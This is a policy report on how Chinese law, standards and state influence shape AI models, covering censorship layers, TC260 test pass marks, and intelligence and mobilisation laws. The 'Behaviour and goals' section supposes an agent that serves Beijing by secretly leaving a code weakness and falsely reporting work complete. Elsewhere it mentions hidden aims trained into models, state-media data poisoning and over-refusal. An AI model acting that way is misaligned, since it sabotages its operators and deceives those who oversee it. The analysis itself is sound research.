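# Must AI Models Serve the State? Legal Duties on Developers in China and Elsewhere, and What They Mean for International AI Safety

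## What would it mean for a model's goals to serve a state?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and software agents on such models, and hundreds of millions of people use them, many for questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Governments care what answers those people get, and they also want to use the models in their own work. Since August 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values. The US Defense Department has pressed suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks.

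Critics sometimes say that a model built under such rules serves the state. This can mean that the law limits what the model may say, that the developer must let the government use the model as it wishes, or that the model itself works towards the government's goals. Any one of these could be true of a model without the other two. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers shape a model.

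### Four layers, one question

Developers and operators can shape a model's answers at four points: the text used for training, the fine-tuning that follows, the written instructions given to the finished model, and the filters around it. The question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" illustrates what each kind of intervention can do. The Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in Beijing that year, and Chinese censors treat the question as off limits.

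Training starts from a very large body of text, most of it from the web. It adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts that text well. The weights then stay fixed, and the model does not go on learning while people use it (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). If a developer deleted every account of the Tiananmen crackdown before training, the model could not describe it unless somebody supplied the facts later. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make this point about data filtering in general. In practice some accounts slip through, and Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, consider it effectively impossible to remove all objectionable content from data on this scale. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the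 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, according to Cywiński (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, so they must have learned some of the facts.

A state can also shape training data without involving the developer, by filling the web with its own text and removing other people's. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long strings of words with those articles. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would leave most of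 the matches in the data.

The same team gave Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, though less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained one said no and cited the "people's democracy". *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) describes how deletions and self-censorship also shape a model, through what is missing from its training text. All of this can happen without the developer intending it. Some developers work against it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose makers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text,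 citing, among other reasons, a Latvian regulator's domain restrictions that bind across the EU.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin lists as a misconception the idea that it only adds a layer of politeness and refusals to a neutral model. The model wasn't neutral before fine-tuning either, because its training text had slants of its own. A developer who wants the Tiananmen question to go unanswered can include similar questions among the examples, with an apology as the correct response. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, normally writes out its reasoning before it replies. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked it to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square,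 it produced an apology and no reasoning. Such refusals persisted when they ran the model outside DeepSeek's own service.

Written instructions take much less effort. The operator of a service, who may not be the developer, places a system prompt before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. An operator could tell the model to change the subject when a user mentions 1989, or to answer as a historian would, and could swap one instruction for the other in a minute. But these instructions can have unintended effects. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shifted towards Musk's politics after what Ball and Hackemann take to be changes to its system prompt, and an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler.

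Filters are separate programs that check the user's question before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. Ablove and colleagues recorded the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025. Four of the services (DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and Kimi) blocked the Tiananmen question in Chinese every time before it reached the model. Answers were blocked less consistently. Of the 349 queries whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked in all five trials, as would be expected if the filter reacts to the wording of each answer. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote that Xi Jinping does, but the service showed a content warning instead. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) records that DeepSeek's interface for programmers has returned only an error message, "Content Exists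 Risk".

The requirements for using each layer differ a good deal. The middle columns of the table below follow Ball and Hackemann's grades, and the last column shows what happens when a developer publishes the weights.

| Layer | What one must control | Computing cost | Depth of the change | Travels with published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The original training run | Very high | Fundamental | Yes |
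| Fine-tuning | The weights | Moderate to high | Persistent, though further training can undo it | Yes |
| Written instructions | The running service | Negligible | Superficial | No |
| Filters | The running service | Up to moderate | Superficial | No |

### What open weights carry abroad

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, have published the weights of leading models, and people outside China use them widely.

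A company in Brazil that downloads such a model gets the results of its training data and fine-tuning but not the filters on the developer's website, and it writes its own instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, while a restriction in the weights goes with every copy. How far a national rule reaches in practice therefore depends on how the developer complies. If it complies by fine-tuning the model and then publishes the weights, users in countries with no such rule get the refusals too.

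People who download R1's weights need not keep its refusals. Lin reports that some independent groups have fine-tuned the model on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, and that others have found and removed the weights most closely tied to censorship. Both say the model largely kept its other abilities. This fits Lin's point that fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than adding a separate layer on top. The refusals are part of the model, but competent outsiders can change that part when the weights are open. When the weights are closed, outsiders cannot change it and often cannot tell which layer a refusal comes from.

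The largest Chinese models may not stay this easy to obtain. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft that would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for models that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained using "important data", and for models that rank among the world's top ten. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters have had to register since 16 October, while the ministries take comments, and that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If the exemptions survive, open weights will probably remain available abroad, perhaps with more paperwork for the largest models.

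### Behaviour and goals

So far this report has discussed restrictions on a model's outputs, which require it to give a particular response on a topic, or none. A goal involves more than this. In the sense that matters for safety, a system has a goal when its choices keep tending towards some outcome as circumstances change, including circumstances its training did not cover, and when it finds another route if the first one closes. This definition concerns function and leaves consciousness aside, in keeping with Lin's advice to reserve words like "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified roles. It is relevant even to a text predictor, because once a developer connects the model to tools and feeds the results of each action back into the next prompt, the whole loop can work as a decision-maker.

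Suppose a ministry in Taiwan uses a Chinese open-weight model as an agent to maintain its servers. A trained refusal to discuss Tiananmen wouldn't affect the job, because the subject wouldn't come up. But a model with the goal of advancing Beijing's interests might deliberately leave a weakness in the code and report the work as complete. Evidence of such a goal would have to come from situations like this one, where no one has asked a political question.

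A refusal is poor evidence by comparison. It may not come from the model, as the Qwen example shows. Ablove and colleagues had to read the network traffic on DeepSeek's website to tell a blocked question from a trained refusal. A refusal may also have little to do with the Chinese state. Naseh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a public set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive in China. It refused about 83% of them, and the team found that a large fraction of the prompts were harmful requests in their own right.

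Even a political refusal that comes from the model's weights can be a narrow habit triggered by the wording of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions on sensitive subjects but refused in Chinese on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The English answers count against a general aim of hiding the facts. The model could still aim to hide them only from Chinese readers, but a learned link between Chinese wording and refusal explains the same result while assuming much less. Conversely, a model that talks freely about 1989 could still favour some government when it acts.

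### What states ask for

Laws and contracts bind people and companies, and their demands on AI developers fall into three kinds.

A content rule is a legal requirement on what a model may produce. Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), better known as the Interim Measures, requires providers and users of these services to uphold core socialist values and bars them from generating, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power.

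A duty to serve is a developer's legal or contractual obligation to give the state access, data, help or unrestricted use of a model. The US Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses" falls into this category.

A frontier safety duty is an obligation to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models, known as frontier models. The usual examples are large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

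A state can impose any of these without the others. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in China, and Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop and use the technology without offering such services. A laboratory could therefore build a very dangerous model for internal use and have no duties under this content rule. Only a separate safety duty would apply. The Pentagon's demand concerns what the armed forces may do with a model and doesn't affect the answers chatbots give the public. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship outright, but they also describe the Trump administration pressing companies to remove instructions about diversity and inclusion.

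The boundaries are unclear in places. The Chinese list of banned content includes the promotion of terrorism, which most governments would also want a model to refuse. The AI Act makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities, which looks a little like a duty to serve. But the purpose of that access is different, because a regulator that inspects a model to check its developer gains no right to use the model for its own work.

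None of these demands explicitly requires a developer to give a model goals of its own. The wording of the clause on core socialist values comes closest, but it is addressed to providers and users, who could in principle filter out forbidden answers, whatever the model would have written. Developers may do more than the text requires, and training for one purpose can have effects that nobody required.

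The first question is what the law in China, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere requires of developers, and how far their models reflect it. The second is how those obligations affect international AI safety, including whether they make the models themselves more dangerous, whether unequal safety duties intensify competition between states, and what governments could still agree on when they want different things from their models.

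## What must an AI model do under Chinese law?

Chinese law regulates AI models through duties on the companies that offer them to the public. Most of these duties are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other central agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect on 15 August. More than three years later, no general AI law has replaced them.

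The Measures have only 24 articles, most of them abstract. They require providers to uphold the Party's values but give no way to measure whether a model complies. Developers have to use a technical standard for that, which lists risks and sets sample sizes and pass marks.

### Who has to comply

Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model through a programming interface, for others to build into their own software, also counts as a provider. The rules also apply to foreign companies, though Chinese regulators have little power over those with no presence in the country. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the regulator call on other agencies to take "technical measures", which can mean blocking it.

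Article 2 of the Measures exempts technology that is not offered to the mainland public, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications. The Measures would therefore not apply to a Shanghai bank that runs an unfiltered model for its own analysts, or to a Hangzhou start-up that sells a chatbot only in Indonesia, though other Chinese laws would still apply to both.

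It is less clear whether the Measures apply to open-weight models. The Measures do not mention publishing weights, and a developer that only uploads a file may not count as providing a service. The question has mattered little so far for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, because all three also run public chatbots in China.

Under Article 9, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content. A chatbot company is therefore responsible for its model's output roughly as a newspaper is for its own articles, and it can't easily defend forbidden text by arguing that the user asked for it.

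### Twelve values and a list of bans

Article 4 begins with the duty to uphold core socialist values. The official list sets four goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for individuals (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). The Communist Party adopted the list in 2012, and since 2018 the constitution has committed the state to promoting these values.

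This is hard to apply as a legal duty for software. It is unclear, for example, what a chatbot must do to uphold "dedication" when a user asks for a recipe. Several of the words also have official meanings that most foreign readers would not expect. "Democracy" here includes the "people's democracy" that appeared in Llama 2's output after Waight and colleagues trained it on Chinese state media.

The bans that follow are more specific and cover inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security and interests, harming the nation's image, inciting separatism, and undermining national unity or social stability. They also cover promoting terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred, as well as violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Several of these bans protect the state from criticism. The ban on harming the nation's image has no obvious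 limit, since even an accurate account of a food-safety scandal could harm that image.

The rest of Article 4 resembles AI rules elsewhere. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and make their services more transparent and accurate. Article 5 encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but does not require it.

When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or suspend them, keep the records and report that too.

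### What the regulator gave up in 2023

The regulator's April 2023 draft, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), was stricter than the final text. The table compares the two.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as public services | Public services only |
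| Core socialist values | Generated content must reflect them | Those who provide or use a service must uphold them |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
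| Users' identity | Real names | No such clause |
| After forbidden output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Correct the problem, with no deadline, and report it |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None in the Measures, which refer to penalties in other laws |
| Foreign services | No separate article | Regulator can arrange technical measures against them |

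Most of these changes helped developers. No provider can guarantee that everything its language model writes is true, so the draft's accuracy rule would have put every provider in breach from the start. The final text instead requires providers to make an effort to ensure accuracy. It also excludes research and internal use, so a company can experiment before it has worked out how to make a model compliant.

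The political bans hardly changed. The final text dropped a ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it added bans on content that harms national security, the nation's image or social stability. The new wording on core socialist values may matter more. The draft required generated content itself to reflect these values, which could have applied to every answer. The final text requires people to uphold them when providing or using the service, which leaves more room for answers that have nothing to do with socialism.

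### Filing and the security assessment

Article 17 imposes two further duties on providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They must carry out a security assessment, and they must file information about their algorithms with the regulator under separate rules on recommendation algorithms. These duties almost certainly apply to a general chatbot that discusses the news, but probably not to a tool that removes backgrounds from photographs.

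The Measures do not explain what the assessment under Article 17 involves. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained it in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which specialists usually call TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, the document gave the assessment a clear standard.

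A provider that follows TC260-003 writes a report recording whether its service conforms to each clause, and submits it with supporting evidence when it files. It may hire an outside assessor or do the assessment itself. If it does its own, the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part must all sign the report, so specific managers are responsible for the result.

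A service that fails a clause doesn't necessarily fail the whole assessment. The provider can show that it achieved the same effect in another way, or describe what it has tried and how it plans to meet the requirement. The overall finding is then that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 doesn't specify what the regulator should do in that case, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion.

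*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) turned this document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

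### From values to percentages

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

The eight risks under core socialist values closely follow the bans in Article 4. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, and false and harmful information. None of them is a failure to promote democracy, justice or friendship. The positive duty to uphold the values has become a list of things to avoid, and a model meets it by producing nothing on the list. This makes the duty testable, but the test makes very little use of the twelve values.

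Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, the provider takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which here mainly means containing any of the first 29 risks, the provider must not collect from that source. The provider checks the data again after collecting it and filters all of it before training. An assessor then examines by hand at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and uses software to examine at least 10% of the data.

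The provider keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for this work and for checking answers, and updates it every week. The library must have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the provider chooses what most of the keywords cover.

The tests of the finished model use three banks of questions:

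- At least 2,000 questions that could draw out risky content, covering all 31 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the risks under core socialist values and discrimination.
- At least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

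The provider updates the banks at least once a month. The table gives the pass marks in the 2025 standard.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal and unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
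| Answers to risky questions, by hand and again with software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These numbers are the same as in TC260-003, but most now have a weaker status. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are requirements in the main text, while the others are now in an appendix headed "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and answer everything else.

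### A model that refuses too much

Changes that help a model pass one of the last two banks can make it harder to pass the other. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to apologise whenever a question touches on Chinese politics. (The company and its results are invented, but the pass marks are real.) An assessor draws 300 questions from the bank of questions the model should refuse. One is a request for a leaflet calling on workers to overthrow the socialist system. The chatbot refuses 297 of the 300, or 99%, and passes easily.

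The assessor then draws 300 questions from the bank of questions that the model should answer, such as how the National People's Congress works and who Lei Feng was (a soldier whom the Party celebrates for his selflessness). The model apologises instead of answering 45 of them, or 15%. The limit is 5%, so it fails, even though it would probably do very well on the 2,000 risky questions, since an apology contains none of the 31 risks.

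The company adds several thousand ordinary political questions, with acceptable answers, to the training examples. On the next attempt the chatbot refuses only nine of the questions it should answer. But it also writes leaflets more readily, and it refuses only 276 of the 300 questions in the other bank. That is 92%, so it fails again, this time on the bank it passed before. To pass both, the model has to distinguish ordinary questions about the political system from attempts to attack it.

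A model must therefore answer questions about China's political system and history rather than refuse them all, and its answers must not harm the nation's image or undermine social stability. For many of these questions, the official answer is the easiest to defend, so a developer that wants its model to pass has a reason to teach it the state's account as well as a set of refusals.

The list of risks names no historical event, so developers must decide for themselves how to classify the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989. A neutral question about a date in Chinese history isn't obviously extreme, and a literal reading of the standard might put it among the questions a model should answer. Four of the five services that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked it before it reached the model, presumably because their operators thought an honest answer was riskier for them than an unnecessary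 refusal.

Under TC260-003, providers build the question banks themselves, so they run little risk by having a model avoid some questions. A company can fill the bank of questions the model should answer with ones about pandas, tea and the height of Mount Tai, as long as it covers the required subjects, and leave out those its model avoids. A refusal rate below 5% on such a bank is weak evidence that the model will discuss Chinese history freely. High scores may also partly reflect practice, since the 2025 standard suggests optimising a model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again.

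### Why a filter will not do

On their own, the Measures might allow a provider to leave a model unchanged and catch forbidden answers with a separate filter. The 2025 standard makes this much harder because it applies the 90% mark to "model-generated content", which it defines as the model's original output before any other processing. A filter that replaces a bad answer with a warning therefore doesn't raise the score.

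The provider has to change the model's own output, and fine-tuning is the obvious way. The standard also requires providers to make the safety of generated content one of the main measures of quality during training, and it lists "safety fine-tuning" on specially annotated examples as one method. At least one reviewer must approve each example. This training builds the judgments of annotators, who have passed an exam on the relevant laws and rules, into the model's weights.

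Providers must still check what users type, using keywords, classification software or other means, and must suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider choose and announce its own. If a model runs on a phone or other device, the product must include software that reviews the answers and keeps a log, and must update its keywords when the device connects to the network.

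The standard calls for both blocked questions and trained refusals, which helps explain why researchers find the former on the companies' websites and the latter in the weights that people download.

The 2025 standard relaxed some rules. TC260-003 had banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, which on a strict reading excludes a large part of the foreign web. It had also required providers building on a third-party foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator. Neither clause appears in the body of the 2025 text. Providers may now use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

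### Enforcement

Penalties under the Measures depend mostly on other laws, above all the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no rule, Article 21 lets regulators warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If the provider refuses to make them, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. In 2024 the internet office of Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing, found that an AI writing website had generated banned information. The office warned the operator and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days.

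One local case is weak evidence of how regulators treat the largest developers. Much of the pressure on them probably comes earlier, at filing, when a company wants to launch an expensive new model and the regulator has the company's report. The company then has good reason to fix problems quietly, and no penalty would be published.

Outsiders can't easily tell how closely companies follow the standard either. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from a Georgetown University research centre that translates these documents, says it is unclear how closely developers will follow them as they rush to release new models. It attributes the standards to Chinese leaders' worry about output that the Party finds objectionable. If that is right, companies may take the listed political risks more seriously than copyright or the weekly keyword update.

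### Newer rules and the missing AI law

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. It sets policy for the government and does not expand the content that models are banned from generating. The amendment also raised the maximum fine under the law to 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the 2023 draft of the Measures.

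Separate rules on human-like interaction services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have required providers of these services to train on datasets that conform to core socialist values. Article 7 of the Interim Measures has no such requirement and instead covers lawful sources, intellectual property, personal information and data quality. The Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI in September 2026.

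China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports. Meanwhile, cities and provinces have been drafting their own rules. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state-run weekly, describes this as scouting the way for national regulation.

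Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology, said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical rules for a system's whole life cycle.

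SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean report that draws on Bloomberg, adds that Wang called on developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also announced trial zones where companies in certain industries could experiment under looser rules. The report links the plans to fears of loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the law addresses those fears, it could cover much more than content. In the reported remarks, Wang gave no date for a bill.

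Three days later, the standing committee of China's legislature ended its session without adopting an AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee did ratify the agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

The National Data Administration made the next proposal, publishing draft opinions on data rules for AI on 26 November and taking comments until 6 December, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). Under the draft, AI companies must not generate content that the law bans or that goes against the "mainstream value orientation", according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*, a phrase even vaguer than "core socialist values". But a company could reduce or avoid liability by showing that it followed the law and took reasonable and necessary precautions. This would help developers,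 because training cannot guarantee that a model never produces banned content.

### Outputs, data or values?

Chinese rules most directly regulate the outputs of AI services offered to the public. Article 4 bans certain kinds of content, Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the outputs, and the assessment scores a model on its responses.

The standard also limits what training data a provider may collect and requires the provider to filter that data, but some forbidden material may remain. In a sample of 4,000 items checked by hand, up to 160 can contain a listed risk and the data will still pass. A model could therefore learn facts that it later declines to repeat, which is consistent with Cywiński's finding that Qwen3 models occasionally give correct answers about Tiananmen.

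The rules regulate a model's values only indirectly. An assessor asks questions and counts acceptable responses, and none of the 31 risks concerns whether a model favours the Chinese state when it writes code, manages a server or negotiates a contract. A model can pass with the same score whether fine-tuning has taught it which questions to refuse and which official answers to give, or its training has given it a broad lean towards the Party's positions.

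## Can the Chinese state direct what a developer does with its models?

The content rules cover what a company's AI service may tell the public. They don't entitle the intelligence services to a developer's records or the army to its engineers. Powers of that kind come from other laws, most of them written without AI in mind, and from the influence that the Communist Party and the state have inside companies.

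The Chinese state could make very different demands of a developer. An agency might ask DeepSeek for one user's conversations or for a copy of an unreleased model. The army might want engineers to adapt a model for military planning. An agency might also order a developer to train a hidden aim into a model that foreigners will download. Many governments, including the American one, can compel companies to hand over records, so a demand for a user's conversations would be fairly ordinary. An order to train in a hidden aim would be extraordinary, and Chinese law gives less guidance on it than on the other demands.

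### The intelligence and data laws

The best-known duty is in Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Under Article 14, according to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, an intelligence department acting in accordance with the law may require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant organisation or citizen. Some translators write "request" instead of "require", since the Chinese verb can mean either. The National Security Law of 2015 imposes a similar duty towards the security services, the police and "relevant military organs", according to the same website.

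Neither law defines "support". Handing over a user's conversations would clearly count, and handing over a copy of a model's weights probably would too. The drafters are less likely to have had in mind retraining a model to an agency's specification, but the word "assistance" is broad enough to include it.

The limits are the words "necessary" and "in accordance with the law", and a clause in Article 8 on respecting human rights and protecting the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. In practice the agency decides what is necessary. Article 27 lets a company complain to other authorities about an agency that exceeds its powers, but the company has no clear route to an independent judge. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

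The Data Security Law of 2021 is more precise. Under Article 35, police and state security bodies that need data to protect national security or investigate crime must go through "strict" approval procedures, and the organisations concerned must then cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. That is a small sum for a large developer, but it would have other reasons to avoid a conflict with the security services. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems to include a file of model weights. But Article 35 concerns data that already exists, so it would be hard to use it to order a developer to train a new model.

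These powers affect users differently depending on how they use the model. Someone in Lyon who types a business plan into DeepSeek's own app sends it to a company that has to answer Chinese agencies' requests. If they run the downloaded weights on a local server instead, they send DeepSeek nothing, so it has no records of their use for an agency to demand.

### The new mobilisation law

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, which dates from 2010, sets out how the country would turn its economy to military use. A revision had its second reading on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the legislature's standing committee adopted it three days later. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revised law has 82 articles and took effect on 1 October.

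The April 2026 draft of the revision had one sentence on data, under which the state would set up a system of data services to meet the needs of mobilisation. Article 7 of the final text, printed in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), keeps that sentence and adds that the state will lawfully collect and use data "closely related" to mobilisation and keep it secure. Article 7 doesn't define "closely related".

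Article 8 commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilisation and to building up mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". It doesn't name AI, but two professors did in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), an interview with the military newspaper 中国军网. Xu Kui of the National Defence University said the emerging fields are mainly the oceans, space, cyberspace, biology and AI. Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law said mobilisation now extends to data support and the scheduling of computing power. Their comments have no legal force, but a military newspaper is unlikely to print a reading that the authorities reject.

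A developer in Hangzhou might run a large data centre and supply a coding model to a factory that repairs army drones. In peacetime, if a government survey of mobilisation resources covers the developer, Article 26 obliges it to answer truthfully, completely and on time. Those answers could plausibly include how many AI chips it has. Because the factory has a military repair task, Article 47 requires it to keep reserves of the technology, data and software it would need, and to hold regular drills.

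Once the state decides to mobilise, the company's position changes. Article 49 requires suppliers of technology, data or software for military research, production and repair to put those needs first, so the company would have to serve the drone factory before its civilian customers. If state reserves can't meet the need in time, Article 63 lets governments at county level and above requisition or expropriate civilian resources, according to the Taiwanese report *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* from 聯合新聞網. Article 73 allows controls on information networks, telecommunications and other industries.

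The April draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. Servers easily fit this definition, but it is doubtful whether a model's weights do. Under the draft, if a company refused or delayed, the authorities would first order it to comply by a deadline. After that, they could force it to comply and fine it.

None of these provisions requires the company to change how its model answers a customer in Jakarta. Articles 27 to 29 bear most directly on product design. They provide for a catalogue of construction projects and "important products" closely related to defence. Military bodies propose requirements for anything in the catalogue, and manufacturers must follow the resulting standards in design and production. The law itself lists no products, but if the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, added an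 AI model to the catalogue, the military would have a legal way to influence how developers build it, even in peacetime.

The wartime duties normally apply only after the legislature's standing committee decides that China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests" are under threat. In an emergency, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. The reference to development interests is new. Hung Pu-chao, a scholar at Tunghai University in Taiwan, told Deutsche Welle, in *中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？* (2026), that the term could cover technology and supply chains, and that the party-state itself judges whether a threat exists. On that reading, a severe chip embargo might be enough to trigger the duties.

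### Influence without a legal order

Chinese officials often get what they want from a company without citing any of these laws. They have several ways to do it, and the public evidence for each is uneven.

**Party organisations.** The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. The organisation has no formal power to run a private company. ByteDance, which now makes the chatbot Doubao, promised to strengthen Party work in the company after regulators shut down its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, in April 2018. In an apology published within a day, the founder, Zhang Yiming, wrote that the app had departed from core socialist values. He also promised to expand the company's team of content reviewers to 10,000. Regulators forced the change, so the episode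 reveals little about what the Party committee does on an ordinary day.

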